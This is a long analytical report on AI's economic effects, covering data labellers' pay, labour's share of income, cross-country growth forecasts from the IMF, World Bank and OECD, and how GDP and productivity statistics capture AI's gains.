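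### The people who label data

AI models learn partly from examples that people have labelled, for instance by outlining cars in a photo or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Companies such as Scale AI, Sama, CloudFactory and Appen hire people around the world to do this labelling. Other workers, called content moderators, remove violent or sexual material.

A 2023 investigation cited by the World Bank reported that some Kenyan labellers earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour. The Bank calls this barely above Kenya's minimum wage of about $1.20, though $2.00 is two-thirds higher. Labellers may earn more than they would in other jobs available to them, even if their pay is a very small share of what AI companies spend. By comparison, Anthropic's accounts imply that it gave its employees about $1 billion in shares in one quarter.

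A major reason pay is low is that there are few employers. Suppose a labeller's work is worth $6 an hour to the companies that use it. If many employers competed for her, they would bid her pay up towards $6. A single employer only has to offer slightly more than she could earn elsewhere, perhaps $1.50. Economists call this monopsony. Workers who demand more also risk losing the work, because companies can move it to another country at little cost.

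Filipino workers have described similar problems. For *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in "digital sweatshops"* (2023), The Washington Post interviewed 36 people who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. The research project Fairwork assessed 16 online work platforms and found none met its basic standards.

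Moderators can also suffer lasting harm. In a 2023 lawsuit against Meta and Sama, Kenyan moderators presented diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. These cases show that some workers were seriously harmed without receiving the higher wages or psychological support that such risks would normally require. They can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because people who join a lawsuit may be worse affected than their colleagues.

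Simple labelling is becoming easier to automate. The World Bank used Claude, DeepSeek and other models to label data for its report. Demand seems to be moving towards specialists who can correct a model's answers in medicine, law or mathematics. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the American company xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. This could help a Kenyan doctor who wants extra income, but not a school-leaver who used to outline cars in images. Work in local languages may be an exception, because models still make more mistakes in those languages and need native speakers to correct them.

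### Workers' share and the owners of capital

Very little of the money the most profitable AI companies make goes to their employees. In one quarter, Nvidia had an operating profit of $77.5 billion and operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, of $9.2 billion. Even if all of those expenses were pay, staff would have received about 11 percent of the two combined. This leaves out pay counted in production costs, though suppliers employ most of the factory workers. If such companies become a larger part of an economy, labour's share of income can fall even if no one loses a job to AI.

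Evidence from whole economies is limited. The World Bank cites a study of European regions in which each doubling of a region's AI innovation reduced labour's share of income by 0.6 to 1.6 percent. From an average share of 52 percent, that would be a fall of about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The Bank gives 0.20 to 0.53 points, perhaps because that range refers to an increase smaller than a doubling. The effect is small either way, and it came mainly from lower pay for medium- and high-skilled workers. The study covers regions that develop AI, so it is weak evidence about countries that only use it.

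A fall in labour's share of income would matter less if everyone owned stock. But the richest 10% of US households own about 90% of the stock held by households, according to Federal Reserve estimates. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders through dividends and buybacks in one quarter, three times its operating expenses. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026.

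*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains how automation can widen such gaps over time. In many standard models, people respond to higher profits by saving and investing more, until the return on capital falls back to its old level and workers receive the lasting gains. In the paper's model, saving does not rise enough to bring the return all the way back down. Wealthy people then grow richer faster, while wages may stagnate and workers without savings gain nothing from the higher return. For example, $1 million invested for 20 years grows to $2.7 million at 5 percent a year and to $3.9 million at 7 percent.

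The United States accounted for about 73 percent of corporate investment in AI in 2024, according to UN figures in Firstpost's *AI investment is reshaping world economy* (2026). People anywhere can in principle buy shares in American companies, but most people in low-income countries have little or nothing to invest, so they will mostly gain as users, if at all.

Ownership would matter even more if machines could do nearly all work. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every economically valuable task. As computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages could keep rising if there are always harder tasks left for people. Wages collapse if machines can do everything, and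 could fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

Labour's share of income can fall without pay falling, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. If output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 6 percent, workers still receive 60. But owners' income rises from 40 to 940, and people who own nothing share in the increase only through cheaper goods, gifts or government payments.

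## Will AI widen the income gap between countries?

In most forecasts, AI raises incomes more in rich countries than in poor ones, mainly because rich countries use it more. In the main forecast that covers poorer countries, the income gap after ten years would be at most about 3 percent wider than without AI. But these forecasts assume much weaker AI than exists now, and they leave out two possibilities that could matter far more. AI could provide services that poor countries have never had, or it could take over most of the work their people are now paid to do.

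### How economists turn task savings into growth forecasts

Many forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of it:

economy-wide gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

If taxi rides make up 2 percent of output and better navigation cuts their cost by 10 percent, the economy gains 0.2 percent. The labour and fuel that drivers save can produce something else of about the same value. Multiplying an activity's share of output by its cost saving works well for small improvements in things an economy already produces, and less well for large changes or new services.

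Economists disagree widely about the inputs to this simple formula. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), lists Acemoglu's inputs for the United States alongside those of Aghion and Bunel (2024). The fourth row is an inference. The savings apply only to labour costs, and a labour share of 57 percent reproduces both totals.

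| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is almost ten times as large because the differences between the inputs multiply, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

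The World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (Albert, Selcuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a median estimate that AI will add 0.6 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, close to the 0.5 points that computers and the internet once added. Forecasts for the whole world are just as uncertain. The IMF's 2026 outlook gives a range of 0.1 to 0.8 points of extra growth a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The World Trade Organization expects AI to raise global output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). That is roughly 0.8 points a year, the top of the IMF's range.

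### A forecast for one rich and one poor country

The same method shows why the gains differ between countries. The numbers here are invented, and the cost saving already allows for labour's share.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Output from tasks AI could help with (exposure) | 40% | 25% |
| Share of that work in which firms adopt AI within ten years | 50% | 20% |
| Cost saving where they adopt it | 15% | 15% |
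| Gain in output | 3.0% | 0.75% |

The rich country gains four times as much as the poor country, which gains 0.75 percent. The poor country's gain would rise to 1.9 percent if it matched the rich country's adoption, but only to 1.2 percent if it matched the rich country's exposure instead. In proportional terms, adoption accounts for two-thirds of the difference and exposure for one-third.

The World Bank found the same split when it applied Acemoglu's approach to data from 52 countries. It expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those elsewhere, with about two-thirds of the difference due to lower adoption. The result is therefore sensitive to how adoption is measured, which is disputed. If adoption in the two invented countries differed by Microsoft's ratio of 1.8 to one, the poor country would gain about 1.05 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

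Forecasters usually assume that AI saves the same percentage everywhere, which may overstate the gains for poor countries. Where wages are lower, as at the Nairobi accounting firm, a subscription at the same price uses up more of the saving.

A fourfold difference between gains this small also does little to widen the income gap. Suppose income per person is $60,000 in the rich country and $1,000 in the poor one. Gains of 3% and 0.75% would add $1,800 and $7.50, raising the ratio between the two incomes from 60 to about 61. Nearly all of the gap after ten years would have been there at the start.

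### What the IMF and the World Bank expect

Cerutti and colleagues went further than a single formula. They first estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each part of the world:

productivity gain = gain in a benchmark country × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI can affect most. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it, and low-income countries score about 0.35. Access equals one unless something blocks a country from getting the technology. The researchers then put these gains into a model of the world economy in which firms invest, regions trade and central banks respond to inflation.

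| Extra GDP after ten years | Low case, % | High case, % |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Low-income countries" | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rest of the world | 0.7 | 2.2 |

In the high case, America's lead over the low-income group would be 2.6 percent larger after ten years than without AI. Comin and Mestieri's figures for the two centuries to 2000 imply that the gap between Western and other countries widened by almost 8 percent in an average decade. So even this optimistic forecast implies slower divergence than the average over those two centuries.

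The label "low-income countries" is misleading, because the World Bank classes all eight countries in the group as lower-middle income: Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal. The last row is probably a better guide to the poorest countries, because it mainly covers countries that the other groups leave out. But the model assigns them the same exposure and preparedness as the group above.

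Trade and investment seem to spread the gains in this model. The model's inputs, weighted by sector size, imply that AI raises productivity roughly four times as much in the United States as in the low-income group, but American GDP rises only twice as much. The model doesn't include unemployment. It also has no foreign ownership, so it can't subtract profits that a country's AI suppliers or investors take abroad.

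Two variations show how much policy could widen or narrow the gap. If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China had only half the access to AI, their extra GDP would fall by about one percentage point, and the American gain would be more than three times that of the low-income group. If these countries instead became as well prepared for AI as their best-prepared peers, the gap would shrink but not close. To match those peers, the low-income group would have to raise its preparedness score by about a quarter.

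The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also expects advanced economies to gain more in the short run. Its paper *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* gives the same two reasons: many emerging economies have fewer knowledge-based industries and are less prepared for AI. But these forecasts all assume that AI gains depend on the jobs a country has now and on how ready it looks, so they don't independently confirm one another.

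In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the fastest an economy can grow without raising inflation) from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3. Their output would then take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25. Part of their lead comes from faster population growth, so catching up in income per person would take even longer.

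These figures make more sense as growth rates in a world where AI has already transformed productivity than as averages for the 2020s, which is how the World Bank describes them. Most of the decade is over. If advanced economies grew by 1.2 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, they would need to grow by 7.2 percent a year from 2026 to 2029 to average 3.6 percent.

These figures are also a poor measure of the adoption gap. The World Bank credits them to its economists Kose and Stamm, whose analysis in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) makes the same productivity assumptions for rich and poor countries and calls its scenarios "illustrative upper-bound exercises". In the most optimistic scenario, global productivity growth reaches 2.7 percent a year, matching the best decade on record. If every country reached the same high rate, those that had been growing slowly would show the biggest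 increase, however much AI they used. Advanced economies may therefore gain more in this scenario partly because they had been growing slowly.

### Can a country gain from other countries' AI?

A country that uses no AI can still buy things that AI has made cheaper. The most detailed study of this effect comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, start with a gain for each industry in each country:

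industry's productivity gain = 30% × exposure × increase in adoption

The 30 percent is an average from experiments on tasks such as coding and customer service. If AI could help with half the tasks in banking and adoption rose by 40 percentage points, banks would become 6 percent more productive over ten years. The researchers put these gains into a model that tracks what each industry buys from every other, at home and abroad.

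In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. After ten years, AI would make the country at the top of the range about 10 percent richer and the one at the bottom 1 percent richer. The United States does well, as do countries that specialize in knowledge-based services, such as Switzerland and Britain. The central scenario assumes that AI spreads as computers and the internet did. If it spread like mobile phones, the average gain would be about 50 percent larger, and if it spread like electricity, about 40 percent smaller.

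Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. Filippucci and colleagues also modelled each country as the only one that does not adopt AI, to see how much it could gain from imports alone. Such a country pays less for imports, but its exports bring in less because its rivals sell competing exports more cheaply. The loss is largest for countries that export services such as finance or software, where AI cuts costs most.

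Figures from the paper by Cerutti and colleagues give a rough idea of the amounts. The paper groups traded products that depend heavily on AI-exposed work, including software, finance, telecommunications and medicines. Suppose the world prices of all these products fall by 10 percent and each country trades the same quantities as before.

| Country group | AI-intensive imports, % of GDP | AI-intensive exports, % of GDP | Net effect, % of GDP |
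|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 2.4 | 1.3 | +0.11 |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.01 |
| "Low-income countries" | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.02 |
| Rest of the world | 3.1 | 1.2 | +0.19 |

Countries that export little of this kind, probably including many of the poorest, gain slightly overall. But none of the amounts is large, so poor countries can't expect to become much richer just because other countries use AI.

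Some countries have much more at stake than the averages indicate. In the Philippines, for example, a 10 percent fall in the price of outsourced services would cost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, even if the country lost no contracts. The IMF model largely misses this risk because it classes administrative and support services, including call centres, as work that countries don't trade.

Exchange rates could also make exporting harder for poorer countries. Cerutti and colleagues expect large American productivity gains in services that people rarely buy from abroad, such as health care and education. As those services become cheaper, the dollar would fall in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. Exports from those countries would then become more expensive relative to American ones.

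Trade may also spread knowledge. A Mexican factory that buys software from an American supplier may learn to use AI from it. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed strong learning of this kind, the estimated productivity gains tripled in some Latin American countries and rose by 30 to 40 percent in several Central and Eastern European ones. In most other countries the extra gain was small, even though the assumed learning was much stronger than past research on innovation had found.

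The OECD study reports results only for OECD and G20 members, none of which is a low-income country. It uses trade data from 2019 and leaves out both the cost of supplying AI and the possibility that companies will use AI to bring outsourced work home. Its growth figures don't apply to poorer countries, though its finding about imports probably does.

### The case for a wider gap

Some economists think these models understate the danger. Cerutti and colleagues report that Alonso and colleagues (2022), who studied robots that replace unskilled workers, found that advanced countries could gain while output in developing countries fell. This could happen if robots made investment in rich countries so profitable that investors moved their money there. Workers in poor countries would then have fewer machines and vehicles to work with and would produce less.

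The UN Development Programme also warned of divergence between countries in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025). The World Bank urges countries to adopt AI quickly, but its chief economist, Gill, said AI could widen the gap if developing economies lack the conditions they need to benefit, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). At the time, the Bank forecast that growth in developing economies would slow to 3.6 percent in 2026.

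Historical evidence mostly supports the view that AI will widen the income gap between countries. The Industrial Revolution widened it, and computers did so on a smaller scale. Computers added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to America's annual labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, but much less to Europe's, because businesses such as shops were slower to use them there. If a region as rich and well educated as Europe fell behind in using computers, poor countries could easily fall behind in using AI.

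### The case for catching up

The main argument against a widening gap is that AI supplies expertise, which poor countries lack most. The World Bank points to tutoring, medical advice and legal help, where the main obstacle has been the cost of an expert's time. Forecasts that use Hulten's theorem largely leave out this benefit because they include only savings on work that someone already does.

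Suppose a country's few radiologists read 1,000 scans a year for $30 each, and software cuts the price to $1. A forecast based on Hulten's theorem would include the $29 saved on each of those scans, or $29,000. The lower price also lets 20,000 more people have a scan. If the most each would pay is spread evenly from $1 to $30, they gain $14.50 each on average, or $290,000 in total. The forecast would miss this gain, which is about nine-tenths of the benefit. It would miss much less in a rich country, where most people who need a scan already get one.

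This is a good reason to think the forecasts are too pessimistic about poor countries, but it does not show that incomes will converge. A diagnosis helps only if the patient can get treatment, and the trials in Kenya and Nigeria have not yet shown that AI advice makes patients healthier. Better schooling could raise incomes, but only after today's pupils start work. The World Bank thinks such services are probably already raising living standards, but says nobody has measured by how much.

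Poor countries have sometimes skipped a stage that rich countries went through. Cerutti and colleagues cite M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which brought financial services to people who had never lived near a bank branch. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at far lower cost than its American rivals. M-Pesa is the more useful example for a poor country because it needed only basic phones and a mobile network, but most uses of AI need more than that.

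Businesses in developing countries are optimistic about AI. In the World Bank survey, firms in six developing countries expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent over three years with the same workforce, compared with 7 percent among American firms. The developing-country firms' expectations also varied much more with the pace of AI development, from 2 percent if it is slow to 21 percent if it is fast. Most of these firms had little or no experience with AI, so their estimates reflect hope more than knowledge.

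On balance, the evidence for a wider income gap is stronger, because it is based on differences in AI use that researchers can already measure. Gaps in health or education could still narrow. A village that gets its first competent medical advice from AI may gain more than a city that already had plenty, even if the city's income grows faster.

### What does a $75 trillion opportunity add up?

Some estimates are much larger. Oxford Economics' *Powering Low-Income Countries' AI Opportunity* (2025) says low-income countries could gain up to $75 trillion a year, well over half of what the world now produces. The consultancy prepared the report for ENACT, which presented it at an event on energy and AI.

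The total combines $53 trillion from better access to energy and $22 trillion from better access to capital. Neither figure estimates what AI itself would add, since more electricity would make a country richer even without AI. The calculation is closer to an estimate of how rich these countries would be with far more electricity and investment, which is a reasonable but mostly separate question.

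The report also says that nearly 3.7 billion people would benefit. That is more than half the population of all developing countries, so its "low-income countries" must include many that the World Bank puts in higher income groups. The gain is about $20,000 a year per person. By comparison, the high case in the IMF model adds 2.7 percent to the output of its low-income group after ten years, or $27 for someone with an income of $1,000.

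### AI has outrun the assumptions

The central OECD forecast counts a task as exposed if a language model from 2023 could speed it up substantially. AI has improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu's assumption that AI is worth using in only 23 percent of exposed tasks also looks low now that AI of a given ability is so much cheaper.

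Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out most of what AI could do for research, because it is based on one-time savings in office tasks and can't capture a lasting rise in the rate of invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this omission the biggest problem with his paper and argues that even fairly modest changes in how scientists work could double productivity growth. This objection has become stronger, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

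Better AI does not by itself help poor countries catch up, because countries that don't use it miss out on larger gains as it improves. In the earlier example, suppose AI can help with 50 percent more tasks in both countries and saves twice as much on each. The rich country's gain rises from 3 to 9 percent and the poor country's from 0.75 to 2.25 percent. The rich country still gains four times as much, but the ratio of its income to the poor country's rises from 60 to 64 instead of 61. If the poor country also adopted AI as widely as the rich one, the ratio would rise only to 62.

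The World Bank therefore treats the speed of adoption as the most important unknown. In its main scenario, the adoption gap between high-income and developing countries grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035, which the Bank takes as a sign of growing inequality. But the ratio between the two adoption rates would shrink by more than half over that decade, because use rises more than tenfold in developing countries and can't rise much more than fourfold in high-income countries, where it starts above 24 percent. By 2055 the gap in points would also narrow, to 20, with 95 percent of people in high-income countries using AI and 75 percent in developing ones.

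The scenario's starting point is also doubtful because it is based on ChatGPT's traffic, which largely excludes China. Microsoft puts AI use in the Global South at 16 percent, and a tenfold rise from there would exceed 100 percent. The poorest countries could follow something like the Bank's path, but developing countries as a group are probably much further along it already.

Slow adoption can cost a country income even if it catches up later. In a World Bank model of Poland, the income lost during the years of lower output was never recovered.

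### If AI learns manual work

Most people in poor countries work with their hands, so robots could affect them far more than chatbots do. The World Bank compares two paths to 2035. On the moderate path, 2.5 percent of the occupations that AI can't yet affect become exposed each year, and a quarter of jobs in developing countries are exposed by 2035. On the advanced path, the rate is 10 percent a year and AI spreads to routine manual work, including many factory and farm jobs, so more than half of jobs are exposed.

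The difference in exposure between high-income and developing countries grows on both paths, from 11 percentage points today to 21 on the moderate path and 27 on the advanced one. But on the advanced path, the ratio of high-income to developing-country exposure falls from about 2 to about 1.5. By the logic of Hulten's theorem, the lower ratio would give poor countries a larger share of the possible gains.

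That logic is least reliable here, because low wages would discourage farms and factories in poor countries from using robots, while their exporters would still have to compete with producers abroad that use them. Greater exposure could therefore subject poor countries to this competition long before it raises their productivity.

### If machines could do almost all work

In Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. So if computing costs about the same everywhere, a Kenyan and an American who do the same work would end up with about the same wage. The difference in their incomes would then come almost entirely from what they own.

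In this invented example, income from capital grows tenfold in both countries, and wages in both settle at $500 a year.

| Average yearly income per person | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before | $36,000 | $800 |
| Income from capital before | $24,000 | $200 |
| Wages after | $500 | $500 |
| Income from capital after | $240,000 | $2,000 |

Total income in the poor country rises from $1,000 to $2,500, so the average person there is better off. But the rich country's income grows from 60 times the poor country's to 96 times. Someone in the poor country who owns nothing sees their income fall from $800 to $500, and prices would have to drop by more than a third for them to be able to buy as much as before.

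This thought experiment may never happen. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030. People may also keep paying for human carers, teachers or musicians even if machines could replace them. But if it did happen, the usual route out of poverty would close. Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich by starting with cheap labour and using what they earned to build up capital and skills. A country that had not done so before machines took over the work would have little to start with.

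Some poor countries have minerals that would still be needed to build machines. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has tantalum, which could become more valuable if production of computers and robots booms. Even this is uncertain, because Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to reduce the need for natural resources as well as labour. Minerals also enrich a population only if the money reaches it, which has rarely happened in Congo. A crowded country with few minerals, such as Bangladesh, would be in a weaker position because its exports depend mostly on its people's labour.

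## Can official statistics show whether the gains are arriving?

Official statistics can't yet show whether the gains are arriving, even in the United States, where economic data are unusually good. American productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. In low-income countries, any gains so far are probably smaller than the errors in the statistics. National accounts everywhere also leave out some of AI's benefits because nobody pays for them.

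### Free services barely count

GDP mostly values things at their price. Suppose a family in Lagos pays a tutor $5 an hour for 20 hours a month, which adds $100 a month to Nigeria's GDP. If their daughter switches to a free chatbot and learns just as much, that $100 is no longer counted, though the family may spend it on something else that is. A classmate who never had a tutor may gain even more from the chatbot, and her gain adds nothing to GDP.

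Free public services have no price, so national accountants often value them at what they cost to provide. A nurse who earns $200 a month adds $200 a month to recorded output, whether or not a free AI tool helps her find twice as many patients with damaged eyes. Many of the hopes for AI in poor countries concern public clinics and schools, where improvements are least likely to show up directly in GDP. They may show up years later, if healthier or better-taught people earn more.

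Quality is hard to measure even when people do pay. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that American software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a $100 program now costs $110 and the new features are worth $10 to its buyers. Real output has grown by 10 percent, but if statisticians treat the whole price increase as inflation, they will record no growth.

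### What people would accept to give AI up

Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Economists can estimate it for a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this question to about 1,900 American users of AI in March 2026. They offered each person one random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who refused each sum, they estimated an average valuation of $124.50 a month:

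consumer surplus = average monthly valuation × users × 12

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = about $172 billion a year

That is about 0.5 percent of American GDP. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The latest increase came from more users, since the average valuation fell slightly after March.

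These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If every user valued it at that amount, the annual total would be $16 billion. But 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. The researchers capped every valuation at $500, so the true average could be higher. It could also be lower, because the offers were hypothetical and people may refuse money more readily when they know they won't receive it.

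Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue from AI in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the value. That revenue figure excludes sales to businesses, yet almost half of the respondents use AI for work. Some of the surplus may come from help with work that GDP already counts, so adding all of it to GDP could count some benefits twice.

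Surveys like this would also be a bad way to compare benefits between rich and poor countries. A poor person may accept a small sum because she badly needs the money, however useful the service is. Suppose an American with $5,000 a month and a Malawian with $50 would each give up a chatbot for 2 percent of their monthly income. The American would want $100 and the Malawian $1. In dollars, the American's benefit looks a hundred times as large, even if she uses the chatbot to plan holidays and the Malawian uses it to get advice about a sick child.

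Within the United States, valuations were only weakly related to income and much more strongly related to how often people used AI. But income differences between countries are far larger. A survey in Malawi could instead ask how many hours people would work to keep the service, or report valuations as a share of income.

### Spending in one country, output in another

Much AI spending crosses borders, and GDP measures what a country produces rather than what it buys. If an American company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on foreign chips and servers, the national accounts add $100 of investment and subtract $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25.

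Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, applies the same import share to the whole American buildout, using a Federal Reserve model. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The effect was about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom, which encourages people to spend.

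Neither figure shows that AI makes anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one finds a good use for it. GDP also doesn't subtract wear on equipment. If the $75 of equipment lasts five years, the first $15 the data centre earns each year only covers replacing it, but GDP counts that $15 like any other output.

Profits can be recorded in a country where little of the work was done. Suppose a customer in Kenya pays $100 for an AI service that costs $40 to provide. If the American developer has moved ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, the $60 profit counts towards that country's GDP, although the engineers work in California. Ireland's reported GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there. Gross national income better shows who gets the money, because it subtracts profits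 that belong to foreign owners.

Small purchases can distort the accounts of the country that uses AI. The imaginary accounting firm in Nairobi earns $1,200 a month from its clients and pays $50 for its AI tool. If it buys nothing else, it adds $1,150 a month to Kenya's GDP. But if the employee pays for the tool with her own card, the firm's books show no purchase and its contribution appears to be $1,200. Statisticians may also miss the import, so Kenya could be spending a growing amount on foreign AI without any official record of it.

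### Why productivity may fall before it rises

National accounts record a new data centre as an investment, but they leave out much of what firms spend on reorganizing their work to use AI. As a result, measured productivity dips at first and then rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Consider an invented firm with ten workers, two of whom spend a year redesigning its work around AI and training the others.

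| | Before | Year of reorganization | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Unrecorded value of the new way of working | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per worker, counting everything | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 20 percent in the middle year, even though the workers produce as much of value as before. It then rises by 44 percent, but the firm is only 15 percent more productive than at the start. Even 15 percent overstates the gain if the firm needs $50,000 a year to recover its investment, because a third of the improvement is then a return on that investment.

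Firms can be at different points on the curve. Furman thinks that about a tenth of American firms have already gained substantially, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report (冯, 2026). Some others have become less productive because their staff are still learning to use AI, and most have not used it on any real scale. If firms that produce 10 percent of output gain 10 percent, while firms that produce another 20 percent lose 3 percent, the whole economy gains only 0.4 percent.

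The J-curve is a plausible reason for patience, but people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing number. Low productivity growth could mean that firms are investing in ways official statistics don't record, or that AI isn't helping them much. To tell the difference, statisticians would need to know how many hours firms spend on reorganization. In most poor countries, few firms have started reorganizing, so both the dip and the gains are likely to come later.

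### Why saved time may not become output

Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that American workers use AI during 1 to 7 percent of their working hours. If they use it for 4 percent of their hours, on work that would otherwise have taken 6 percent, they save 2 percent of their time. Output rises by about 2 percent if they spend all the saved time on equally productive work, but by only 1 percent if half of it goes to longer breaks or waiting for colleagues. The longer breaks may benefit workers, but GDP does not include that benefit.

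Some estimates of AI's benefits assume that people use all the time they save productively, as The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out. Fan and Nguyen warn against reading their $2.7 trillion of saved labour as extra GDP, partly because people may not use all of that time productively.

Saving time on one task can also fail to raise output if something else limits it. A clinic that writes its notes in half the time will see no more patients if it has only one examination room. And if firms do produce more, most of the gain may go to their customers instead of raising incomes, as it did in the Nairobi example when many firms competed.

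People can easily overestimate AI's effect on their own work, because they notice when a letter takes only five minutes to write but pay less attention to the time they later spend correcting it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of American executives that measured gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived. AI use was widespread in these firms but shallow.

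### What American and European data show

Output per hour, the usual measure of productivity, has been growing quickly in the United States. The trend in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, is very different.

| Measure of US productivity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 3.6% |
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
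| Output per hour, yearly average since 2022 | 2.4% |
| Output per hour, yearly average for 2013–2019 | 1.3% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted, year to the first quarter of 2026 | 0.07% |

The first figure comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) and the second from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The gap between them shows that a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The other three figures come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The last one removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively, and it suggests that almost none of the recent growth came from better technology or organization.

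The choice of measure changes the conclusion. In late 2025 the chance that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth was 57 percent judging by output per hour but only 21 percent judging by total factor productivity, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*

CSIS argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink. Suppose a company has 110 workers but needs only 100 to produce $11 million of goods. When ten leave, output per worker rises from $100,000 to $110,000 without any new technology. In the CSIS analysis, the industries that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours the most. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

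This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the acceleration. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that most of the increase began before generative AI spread. But CSIS used industry data that end in 2024, before companies had today's far more capable AI agents, so its analysis can't rule out a larger effect since then.

Some newer evidence does suggest an effect. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in that sector has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, well ahead of the economy as a whole. The Kansas City Fed found faster growth in industries that use more AI, though AI use explained only a small share of the overall increase. Neither result proves that AI was the cause, since industries that were already growing quickly may adopt it sooner.

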